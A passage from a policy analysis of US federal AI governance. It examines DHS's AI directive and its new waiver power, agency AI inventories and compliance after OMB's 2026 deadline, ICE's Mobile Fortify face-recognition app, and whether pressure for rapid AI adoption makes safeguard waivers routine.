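The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made little use of exceptions under the 2024 memo. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses complied with the minimum practices. OMB gave short extensions to the other five, and the chief AI officer decided that no deployed use needed a waiver. FedScoop reported that the department later created its own risk management framework, as it had promised in its previous compliance plan.

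The department also has a separate internal rule on AI, Directive 139-08. It issued the first version in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to replace a 2023 policy statement by Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive barred staff from:

- relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or the denial of government benefits
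- making or supporting decisions through unlawful or improper consideration of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, or of predicted behavior
- improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on the same grounds
- carrying out unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking of individuals
- sharing data or AI outputs with third parties for uses that violate the law or government policy
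- using AI in any other way that violates the law or government policy

CDO Magazine reported that the directive covered all the department's AI, including systems its intelligence staff used. According to ExecutiveGov, the chief AI officer already led AI governance and oversight under this version.

Revision 01 took effect in September 2026, and the department quietly released it in early October. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that most of the content stayed the same, including the ban on improper mass surveillance. But a new provision lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, as long as the waiver is "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy".

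The revision also changed the chief privacy officer's duty from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. The officer could previously have objected to a waiver because it would weaken privacy, but may now have weaker grounds to object once a waiver has lifted the rule.

Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman pointed out that the chief AI officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. The officer doesn't have to notify Congress or the public, and the waiver has no expiration date.

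Rachel Levinson-Waldman directs the Liberty and National Security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. She called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", even with the condition about law and policy. In her view, any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies. The condition is a legal limit, but the official who grants the waiver is also the first to interpret that condition.

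The provision both critics were responding to could soon matter in practice. In September 2026, ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract. The company's services would let ICE monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behavior before it happens. Whether AI used in that work would break the surveillance ban depends largely on what counts as "improper".

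ICE told Wilkinson that its use of AI is subject to "applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that its technology office would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the revised directive. This doesn't settle the critics' concern, because the directive includes the waiver power. If the chief AI officer had granted a waiver, ICE could do something the directive otherwise prohibits and still comply with it.

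### How this power differs from OMB's waiver

OMB's waiver clause applies only to the minimum practices, but the Homeland Security provision applies to every rule in the directive, so the department can use it to waive a ban as well as a safeguard. The department can't use it to waive OMB's requirements, because it has no authority to exempt itself from a memo that binds it, and because any waiver under the directive must be consistent with government-wide policy, which includes the 2025 memo.

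Suppose the department wanted to deny a benefit based on an AI score alone. The first version of the directive prohibited this, and the revision probably still does, since its overall content is similar. The chief AI officer could now waive that prohibition. The system would still be high-impact, so the minimum practices would still apply. To skip one of these practices, the officer would need a second waiver under OMB's clause, which the department would have to disclose. If Bowman is right about the lack of notice, the public could learn about the second waiver but not the first.

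Because a waiver must be consistent with law and policy, the chief AI officer can't authorize illegal profiling or surveillance. The officer can authorize legal conduct that the department had chosen to forbid, such as surveillance that is improper but lawful. A waiver removes the most protection in those cases, because the directive forbids conduct that existing law allows.

A waiver would matter even more for systems that OMB's safeguards don't cover, such as the address-finding tool ELITE and the AI that the department's intelligence staff use. The directive may be the main AI-specific restriction on these systems, so waiving one of its prohibitions could leave only general law and policy to govern them.

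A chief AI officer can now suspend a prohibition while the directive's published text stays the same. Rewriting the directive leaves a public trace. An under secretary signed the 2025 version, and outsiders could compare it with the earlier text after the department released it. The department could defend the waiver provision as ordinary flexibility, because it can already rewrite or revoke its own directive at any time, and a narrow waiver in an emergency would do less damage than repealing a prohibition.

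As of early December 2026, neither the department nor Congress is known to have responded publicly to these criticisms, and no waiver under the new provision is known. The lack of a known waiver is weak evidence that the officer hasn't issued one, because the department has to disclose so little. On the day Wilkinson's article appeared, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

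## What agencies have reported about waivers and compliance

A waiver should appear in the chief AI officer's report to OMB, in a summary on the agency's website and, if the system is in full use, in the agency's AI inventory. OMB doesn't have to publish the reports, so outsiders depend on the summaries and inventories. By early December 2026, only one waiver had become public in any detail, and the tool it covered apparently didn't need a waiver.

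### How an inventory shows a waiver

The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* contains nine questions about safeguards, which agencies must answer for each high-impact use they have fully deployed. The questions cover testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and feedback. Agencies describe the potential impacts in their own words and choose from set answers for the other eight.

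One of the set answers appears to be "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB" (CAIO stands for chief AI officer). The Department of Energy gave that answer for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to FedScoop. Readers can see from the answer which practice the officer waived, but they have to find the separate public summary to learn why.

Some waivers might never appear in an inventory. Agencies don't have to answer the safeguard questions for pilots, systems in development or retired systems. If an agency waived a safeguard in February and retired the system in November, its next inventory could list the system as retired without mentioning the waiver. Agencies also withheld details of 24 systems in 2025, 15 of them at NASA, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reworking of OMB's data.

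OMB also lets agencies report together twenty kinds of routine commercial AI use, such as transcribing meetings, generating code and unlocking phones with face recognition. Agencies must still list any high-impact use separately, so combined reporting should hide a waiver only if an agency has misclassified a high-impact use as routine.

Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026, but the safeguards weren't due until 3 April. The January versions therefore mostly describe unfinished preparations, and only later versions can show whether agencies finished. OMB told agencies to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect the April deadline, but didn't set a date for the update.

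### The totals for 2024 and 2025

Published totals for 2024 differ because agencies kept adding entries. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* gives the total as of mid-December 2024, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* gives the total five weeks later. For 2025, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses.

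| | December 2024 | January 2025 | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | Over 1,700 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting (2024) or high-impact (2025) | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Extensions | 206 | No updated figure | No longer available |
| Waivers | No figure | No figure | None visible among the 445 |

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% growth in reported AI uses, measured from an early 2024 count of 1,757. The growth was 69% when measured from the final 2024 count.

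The 206 extensions show how unprepared agencies were for the first deadline, in December 2024. If all of them went to the 227 uses in the same count, about nine in ten of those uses needed more time. The proportion was clearly high, but the two figures may not match exactly, because they leave only 21 uses without extensions across the whole government, and Homeland Security alone reported 24 compliant uses that month.

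Agencies most often wanted more time to conduct independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce emerging risks. When deciding on extensions, OMB also considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government work, a consideration close to the second ground for a waiver. Some of these agencies could probably have argued for a waiver instead of taking an extension.

OMB's 2025 file has no extensions to count, but it does contain the agencies' answers about each safeguard. AI Analytics sorted them for all 445 high-impact uses:

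| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

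Each row adds up to 445, which leaves no room for a waived practice unless AI Analytics sorted one under another heading.

The last column looks worse than it is because it includes pilots and systems in development, for which agencies don't have to provide answers. The file also probably leaves out later corrections. The Department of Veterans Affairs told FedScoop in April that it had met the requirements, and it had filled in the answers for 90 deployed uses, but each safeguard in the table is in place for at most 47 uses across the whole government.

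Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, which is a fairer measure, and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most of that data also dates from before the deadline, so it shows how much work agencies had left in early 2026 but not how much they eventually did.

### FedScoop's survey after the April deadline

The best evidence on what happened next comes from FedScoop, which contacted 28 agencies shortly after 3 April 2026. Its reporters asked what each agency had done to comply and compared the replies with the latest inventories. The article describes about fifteen agencies by name, so it isn't a full census, and the reporters couldn't inspect the tests or assessments themselves. But comparing an agency's statement with its own inventory turned out to be useful:

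| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | All nine answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and four others moved to pre-deployment or retired |
| Labor | It had implemented every required practice | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails | Monitoring still in development, independent review not complete |
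| State | It had not decommissioned any AI | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information about appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| GSA | It had not had to terminate any AI for non-compliance | No risk levels for any use |
| EPA | It was still confirming the status of its AI | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | Its two deployed high-impact uses relabeled as not high-impact |

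Veterans Affairs matters most because it has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. If its answers are accurate, the department has the safeguards in place for many systems that affect patients. Labor had only one high-impact system to bring into compliance, although a spokesperson also said the department had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.

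NASA's reply is harder to accept, because an agency that hasn't completed the independent review hasn't met the minimum practices. State's missing information about appeals might not mean it failed to comply, since the memo requires appeals only "when appropriate". GSA's inventory doesn't show which of its uses needed safeguards, so readers can't tell from it whether GSA complied.

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to bring into compliance. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* also reports none.

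EPA was still working on its entries after FedScoop contacted it. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has files dated 7 April and 4 May. The later date alone doesn't show whether EPA finished its remaining safeguards.

### The departments without an update

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, said the shutdown was no excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

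FedScoop reported that Homeland Security had filled in most of the safeguard answers by the time it published its update in July. The update was about three months late. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened "between April and July" with systems that previously had no safeguard information. The department might have completed the work on time and published it late, or it might have kept using systems it should have switched off. The inventory doesn't include completion dates for each safeguard, so readers can't tell which happened.

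The July version also revealed an error that would have hidden a waiver. In January, ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as "pre-deployment", a stage at which an agency doesn't have to answer the safeguard questions. The new entry gave June 2025 as the date the tool went into use. ICE had therefore been using a high-impact system for about a year while the public inventory either omitted it or described it as unfinished.

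In another entry, the Transportation Security Administration left out a safeguard without calling it a waiver. It reported that an appeal process was "not applicable" to Answer Engine, a high-impact screening tool it began using on 11 June. Tom Bowman, the policy counsel who criticized the department's new waiver power, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling. If he is right, a waiver with a written reason would have been more appropriate.

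ICE also retired Hurricane Score, a tool it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Agencies can comply by retiring a high-impact system, although ICE may have dropped the tool for other reasons.

The Justice Department is now the largest gap in the evidence. It has 114 high-impact AI uses, about a quarter of the government's total, but no known inventory from after the deadline. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the department's AI includes tools that predict misconduct by new prisoners and estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that, before the deadline, the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and that other parts of the department had similar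 delays. The department said it was working on all the requirements.

No later update from Transportation, Commerce or HHS has been found either, but those updates would matter much less because the three departments appear to have few high-impact uses. HHS reported two, and Transportation and Commerce have at most two between them, judging by the agency totals in OMB's file. A late inventory could still matter if the departments have put systems in the wrong category, as critics suspect HHS has.

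### The waiver at Los Alamos

FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories don't mention waivers, and that a few list a waiver as an option without using one. It called the Department of Energy "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use, so there may be others, but FedScoop described only Energy's.

The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. Agencies had also often asked for extensions for independent evaluations in 2024, so these reviews may be hard to arrange, especially where few people outside the development team understand the system.

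Energy lists the tool as not high-impact, so the tool needs neither an independent review nor a waiver, but Energy still answered the safeguard questions. It may have treated the tool as high-impact when it granted the waiver and later changed the label, as it did with two other tools at Oak Ridge. The laboratory may instead have applied the rules voluntarily, or someone may have picked the wrong answer from the list.

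The published wording leaves this unclear. Readers can download the spreadsheet behind the entry from the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, but the waiver answer that FedScoop quoted includes no reason or date. If the label is correct, there are no publicly known waivers for high-impact AI.

The waiver probably does little harm. A poor document search can waste a researcher's time or miss a useful report, but the researcher can usually read the documents it finds. The agencies with much riskier systems have disclosed no waivers.

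### Mobile Fortify

Homeland Security's face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, shows what can happen with a high-risk system before anyone has to request a waiver. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use it to identify people they encounter. An officer photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to a CBP system that looks for a match. If there is none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the app checks against the government's largest biometric database.

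The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes a February 2025 privacy threshold analysis, a screening document that helps an agency decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. According to the analysis, officers may use ICE's facial recognition app on anyone, including US citizens. People can't decline the scan, and the government keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years even if there is no match.

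The analysis found that the app required a privacy impact assessment. But ICE and CBP privacy officers decided that existing documents were sufficient, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), in which civil liberties groups objected to the app. That decision concerned the privacy assessment, which is separate from the AI impact assessment that OMB requires. An old privacy assessment of a database may describe how the government stores people's data but is unlikely to show how often a new phone app misidentifies them.

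ICE put the app into operation on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued the 2025 memo. By January 2026, officers had been using it for eight months. In its entry that month in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE classified the app as high-impact and answered "in-progress" for testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, appeals and feedback. ICE wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment.

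Part of the difficulty is that CBP, not ICE, owns and operates the matching models, which the company NEC supplies. ICE reported that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the models itself. CBP may know how accurate they are in general, but ICE's officers use them on the street, where poor light or a moving face could produce more errors than at an airport desk. The 2025 memo requires testing that reflects the expected conditions of use, so a good result from CBP's own operations wouldn't be enough.

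WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by early February 2026, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. WIRED also found that the app can't reliably verify who someone is. A false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. Even at a hypothetical rate of one serious error per 1,000 scans, 100,000 scans would produce 100 serious errors.

ICE probably didn't need a waiver for Mobile Fortify before the April 2026 deadline, so it could use an unfinished system for the first ten and a half months. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* objects that ICE deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. ICE could have tried to call the app a pilot because it was in beta, but it listed the app as deployed, and 100,000 uses would be hard to reconcile with a small trial.

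By the April deadline, ICE had to finish the safeguards for Mobile Fortify, waive the missing ones or stop using the app. In April, FedScoop still described the app as deployed, and no waiver is publicly known. When Homeland Security published its update in July, FedScoop reported that the safeguard answers were generally complete but didn't report what ICE had entered for Mobile Fortify. ICE may have finished the safeguards by then, but it is unclear whether it met the April deadline.

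Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, warning that face recognition is often biased and inaccurate, particularly for people of color. Illinois later sued over the app's use. The state argues that the 15-year storage rule creates a registry of people's biometric data without warrants or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. It also criticizes Homeland Security for rolling back its own safeguards, including a 2023 directive on face recognition.

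The technology has spread to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Homeland Security document with similar plans. The document refers to an "ICE Task Force Module". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Biometric Update considers this probably to be Mobile Fortify. It wasn't clear how local officers would be trained or whether people could challenge a wrong match.

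If the two apps are the same, the expansion would affect several safeguards. An impact assessment based on use by trained ICE officers might not apply to a county deputy who uses the app a few times a year. ICE would also need to reconsider its training, monitoring and appeals, and any waiver it had granted.

### Three explanations for the low number of waivers

The simplest explanation is that agencies don't need waivers because they comply. This may well be true of many medical systems at Veterans Affairs. The department described its precautions in detail in its 2024 inventory, which makes it more plausible that much of the work was done before it filled in the new answers. But Friedler told FedScoop that the 2025 inventory contained less detail and gave her "a lot less confidence" that staff were taking the same care.

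Nobody outside the agencies can easily check these answers, because an agency can report that it tested a system without publishing the error rate or the test data. Past inventories also contained many mistakes. GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the rules. Brookings found that even within Homeland Security, ICE and CBP used the high-impact label differently. ICE excluded systems whose output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while CBP labeled some systems high-impact despite noting that their output wasn't the sole basis.

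Another explanation is that agencies miss requirements without asking for a waiver. The evidence for this is stronger because some of it comes from the agencies themselves. After the deadline, NASA and EPA both had deployed high-impact systems with unfinished safeguards, and neither is known to have waived them. An agency that marks a safeguard "in-progress" admits that it is late, but it doesn't have to write a risk assessment or justify the delay to OMB.

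In 2024, when agencies could ask for more time to comply, they did so for 206 uses. Fewer requests would be expected by April 2026, because agencies had sixteen more months and the 2025 memo dropped some of the older requirements. But it would be surprising if nearly all the remaining problems had disappeared, especially after the government lost so many technical staff. If agencies were using waivers to cover the remaining gaps, there would probably be more than one waiver.

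Agencies can also avoid the safeguards without a waiver by moving a use out of the stricter category. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of that category, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Another 175 stayed in it and eight moved in. The 32 uses moved out far outnumber the known waivers.

Agencies may also be granting waivers that the public doesn't see. A waiver could be recorded in a withheld entry or in a report that only OMB has, or it could be missing from an inventory that the agency hasn't updated. The Defense Department's waivers would appear only in a separate notice. Still, an agency with a waiver has a good reason to publish it, because the waiver allows the agency to keep using the system. Many secret waivers therefore seem unlikely, though a few could easily exist.

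At agencies that reported unfinished work after the deadline, the main explanation for the absence of waivers is probably that they missed requirements without waiving them. The same may be true at Homeland Security. Compliance may explain the absence of waivers for more systems, because Veterans Affairs has almost half of all high-impact systems. Justice's 114 systems could fit any of the three explanations, so they could change this assessment considerably.

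Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies develop their approach to the rules. This wouldn't necessarily be bad. If an agency replaced an "in-progress" answer with a properly justified waiver, the system wouldn't immediately be safer, but the public would know which safeguard was missing and which official had decided to go ahead without it.

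## Whether pressure for speed makes waivers routine

Agencies have disclosed only one waiver in any detail. The worry is that pressure to adopt AI quickly will make waivers routine anyway, and it rests on four claims:

- White House policy rewards agencies that adopt AI quickly.
- The chief AI officer, who alone can grant a waiver, also has to promote AI.
- The waiver test is loose enough for an officer to treat delay as a reason.
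- A waiver costs the agency little.

If all four claims are true, then when a program is ready to launch but its impact assessment isn't, the officer gains by signing a waiver and loses by refusing. The evidence of pressure is strong, but the claim about how much effort a waiver takes is weaker, because an agency often has easier ways to go without a safeguard.

### Who makes the argument

Critics have made different parts of this argument, and the oldest part concerns subjective criteria rather than speed. In May 2024 Amos Toh, senior counsel at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network that Young's memo had "major loopholes" because a chief AI officer could waive a safeguard or decide that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Toh called the criteria "highly subjective" and worried most about law enforcement agencies, which could avoid the safeguards by citing urgent needs.

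Langevin suggested in March 2026 that the administration may have given agencies more discretion because it wanted faster AI adoption and fewer central requirements that could slow it. But the prediction that follows is that agencies will use this discretion unevenly, not that they will all grant waivers routinely.

Tech Policy Press's *Accelerating AI in the US Government* argues that chief AI officers' duties "have shifted from managing risk to speeding acquisition". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), summarizing Anex-Ries's review of the 2025 memo's first year, cited rapid adoption, fewer resources and unclear requirements, and described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". That criticism can apply even where no waivers are issued, since an agency can fill in every form and still have weak safeguards.

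### The push to adopt AI

The pressure for speed is evident in Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Friedler and Selbst quote it. The order gave OMB 60 days to revise the 2024 memo, and Vought issued the revision after 70 days.

In the new memo, Vought told agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI and to write strategies that "elevate AI adoption and innovation as a priority". Their risk policies must contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use. Agency heads must be able to delegate risk acceptance so that "swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". The memo also uses the phrase "speedy deployment", but this is weaker evidence of pressure for speed because the passage is about making the most of existing investments. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the administration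 has made using AI the default. If so, officials who want to delay using it may have to justify the delay.

Four days later, the White House was blunter in its fact sheet on the memo, contrasting its own "forward-leaning" approach with the "risk-averse approach" of the Biden administration. It also announced that agencies would produce an "AI adoption maturity assessment" to track their progress. Agencies that adopt more AI will therefore have progress to show, while one that holds a system back for better testing may look slow, even though it can report the test in its inventory.

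The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, contains nearly 100 policy actions, according to The Government Contractor's *Unleashing AI* (2025). President Trump signed three executive orders alongside it. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) write in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* that the plan and the orders emphasize buying and deploying AI rapidly throughout the government. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that several of the plan's recommendations had become working programs after a year.

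Much of this drive concerns general office tools. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform that offers agencies general-purpose AI. Langevin notes that the platform has drawn scrutiny because it could lead to hasty adoption. According to Will, the State Department now teaches new foreign service officers how to use AI, and one of its officials estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week. Tools like these are usually not high-impact, so agencies can roll them out quickly without waiving any safeguards.

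Agencies classified only about an eighth of the AI uses in their 2025 inventories as high-impact, so pressure to adopt AI is broader than pressure to skip safeguards. Managers of high-impact systems presumably feel the pressure to adopt too.

The Defense Department seems to have gone furthest in treating waivers as a tool for speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 appears to have created a board to remove barriers to AI, with authority to waive internal requirements that don't come from statute. This authority is separate from OMB's waiver. OMB's 2025 memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so the department needs no OMB waiver for those. For its other high-impact systems, only the chief AI officer can waive OMB's safeguards. The board is still relevant because its purpose is speed, which isn't one of OMB's two grounds for a waiver.

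### The chief AI officer's two jobs

Vought wants chief AI officers to "champion their agency's AI goals". The fact sheet describes them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The same officers must also oversee compliance with the safeguards, set up independent reviews and decide on waivers.

These duties conflict when a safeguard is late. An officer who refuses a waiver delays a project the agency wants, and the agency will know who delayed it. If the officer grants the waiver, any harm falls mostly on people outside the agency, perhaps months later, and may be hard to trace to the missing safeguard. Even a conscientious officer could start to give the delay too much weight.

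However, the White House told the officers to promote innovation and adoption "for lower risk AI" and to mitigate risks "for higher-impact AI". Waivers concern only high-impact AI, where the officers' stated task is still to reduce risk, so Tech Policy Press overstates the change when it describes a shift away from managing risk. This division of duties may be harder to maintain in practice, because one person does both jobs and the agency decides which systems are high-impact.

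The conflict also predates the 2025 memo. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined 266 agencies using public information from October 2024. Eighty had publicly named their chief AI officer, and 89% of those officers held another post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. An officer who also runs the agency's computer systems may have to decide whether to waive safeguards that would delay their own project.

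Money was also short. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget justifications. Apart from the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, those that did requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. That would employ perhaps one or two specialists, so the head of the office probably has to rely on the program's own staff to explain why a safeguard is impractical. These figures come from the Biden years, and agencies may have changed their staffing since then.

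There is a reasonable case for making one officer responsible for both promoting AI and preventing harm. An official whose only task was to prevent harm would get no credit for useful AI and might block too much of it. An officer who wants AI to succeed also has a reason to avoid a scandal. The Department of Veterans Affairs would find it harder to introduce its next medical AI tool if the last one had harmed patients. But this reason is weaker if the officer expects to leave before any harm is discovered.

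Vought's memo doesn't define an "unacceptable impediment", so an officer inclined to grant a waiver could interpret the test loosely enough to allow it. But Young's memo used the same test, so any increase in waivers under Vought's would have to come from how officers apply it.

### Staff cuts and human review

Cuts to the workforce create a different kind of pressure. An agency may want a safeguard and have nobody to carry it out.

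Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reported. Rojas proposed letting AI tools do the work and report back to staff.

Rojas attached conditions, though. He said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". They should run without a person only if the agency has a very good risk management framework, has analyzed its networks and has a strong buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. He also wanted continuous monitoring and said the country needed to agree on some rules for AI. He "kind of" disagreed with what he described as the administration's view that AI companies should have free rein, and cited railroads and nuclear energy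 as examples of good regulation.

Other officials at the event were more cautious. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child, because "you are still responsible for the consequences". Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said parts of the agency use only specific models, so that staff can trust their output. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said the institutes were building rules for data and spending into the infrastructure they use to deploy AI, because adding them later would be "like herding cats".

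Rojas was talking mainly about IT and network security, not decisions on people's benefits, but the same shortage could affect high-impact AI. If Agriculture wanted to remove human review from a system that decides on loans, its chief AI officer could waive the human oversight practice. The department could also argue that it doesn't need a waiver, because continuous monitoring by a small team is oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which is all Vought requires.

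Some agencies adopt AI because they lack staff. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) quotes inventory entries that describe an office "already operating lean" and staff "overburdened by manual document handling". One Justice Department entry reads, "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". AI may be a sensible response, since summarizing a complaint is better than leaving it unread. But an office with too few people to read complaints may also have too few to check the summaries.

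The inventory doesn't show whether pressure for speed makes waivers routine. In 2024 OMB asked agencies about the computing resources behind their AI and whether a system could act without direct human involvement. In 2025 it dropped those questions and added one about operator training for deployed high-impact uses. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of these uses, though the true share may have been higher because Veterans Affairs had left all its answers blank at that point.

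The cuts worsened barriers that agencies already faced. In 2024, before the cuts began, 28 of the 42 agencies with compliance plans named barriers to responsible AI use, according to Stanford HAI. Lack of money and lack of expertise were among the most common. FedScoop found that agencies' 2025 plans named largely the same barriers, including a lack of people with AI skills. Some safeguards would probably be late even without pressure on agencies to move faster.

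An understaffed office might find it easier to leave a safeguard unfinished than to waive it, because a proper waiver also takes work.

### The case for moving quickly

Officials say that speed and safeguards do not conflict. Vought wrote that agencies must ensure that rapid innovation "is not achieved at the expense of the American people". An agency needs a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs poorly, and it must stop using AI that lacks the safeguards, regardless of any adoption target.

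That rule can also increase demand for waivers, because officials who take it seriously have a strong reason to seek one when a safeguard is late. Officials who disregard the rule can keep the system running without one.

The administration also argues that excessive process slows agencies down. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker, then a senior White House science official, said the new memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The White House published both statements alongside a promise to maintain strong protections for privacy and civil rights.

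The fact sheet gives an example of how delay could harm patients. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help find small growths in the lungs during cancer screening, and the White House reports that the tool improves detection. If so, every month of unnecessary delay would have meant that some patients were diagnosed later. These cases would not have made the news, because a patient can't know that a tool still awaiting approval would have found the growth. Officials who focus only on the harm that AI causes will miss this kind of loss.

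This is a good argument for faster safeguards but a weaker one for skipping them. Until the department tests the tool, it can't know whether the tool finds more cancers or mostly produces false alarms that send healthy people for biopsies. For urgent cases, Toh suggested that the agency do a short impact assessment before launch and a fuller one when there is less time pressure. That would keep most of the speed and would usually be better than waiving the whole assessment.

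It is also unclear how much useful AI the old rules held back. Neither Barbaccia nor Parker named a system that a safeguard had kept from the public. Das and colleagues show that reported uses rose from 710 to 2,133 between the 2023 and 2024 inventories, while agencies were preparing to meet Young's rules. Some of that growth must reflect fuller reporting, and adoption might have been even faster without the rules, but the figures don't suggest that the safeguards stopped adoption. Barbaccia also blamed procurement, which waiving a safeguard wouldn't fix.

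If a requirement really is useless, OMB can repeal it for everyone, as Vought did with several of Young's.

### Lessons from other waivers and mandates

The "good cause" exception in federal rulemaking shows how common exceptions can become. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it issues the final version. It can skip these steps for good cause, such as when advance notice would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of price controls in the energy industry, where early notice could have disrupted the market.

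Such exceptions can save agencies a lot of time. For a significant rule, OMB can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days for comments in between. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* cites a 2012 GAO survey showing that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without notice.

That figure includes other legal exemptions from notice as well as good-cause claims. Still, it shows that agencies rely heavily on exceptions when the normal process takes months, even though courts can strike down a rule issued without good cause. Agencies risk less by issuing an AI waiver, because someone harmed by it can't challenge it under the 2025 memo. The comparison is also weaker because an agency that wants a binding rule quickly has few alternatives to an exception, while one that wants AI quickly has several alternatives to a waiver.

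*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, defends statutes that let an agency waive major parts of the statute itself. The paper argues that Congress can then write detailed rules without leaving the country stuck with them if they stop working and lawmakers can't agree on a change. One of the main examples is the No Child Left Behind Act, which set school standards that many states couldn't meet by its deadline. The Department of Education eventually released more than 40 states from parts of the act.

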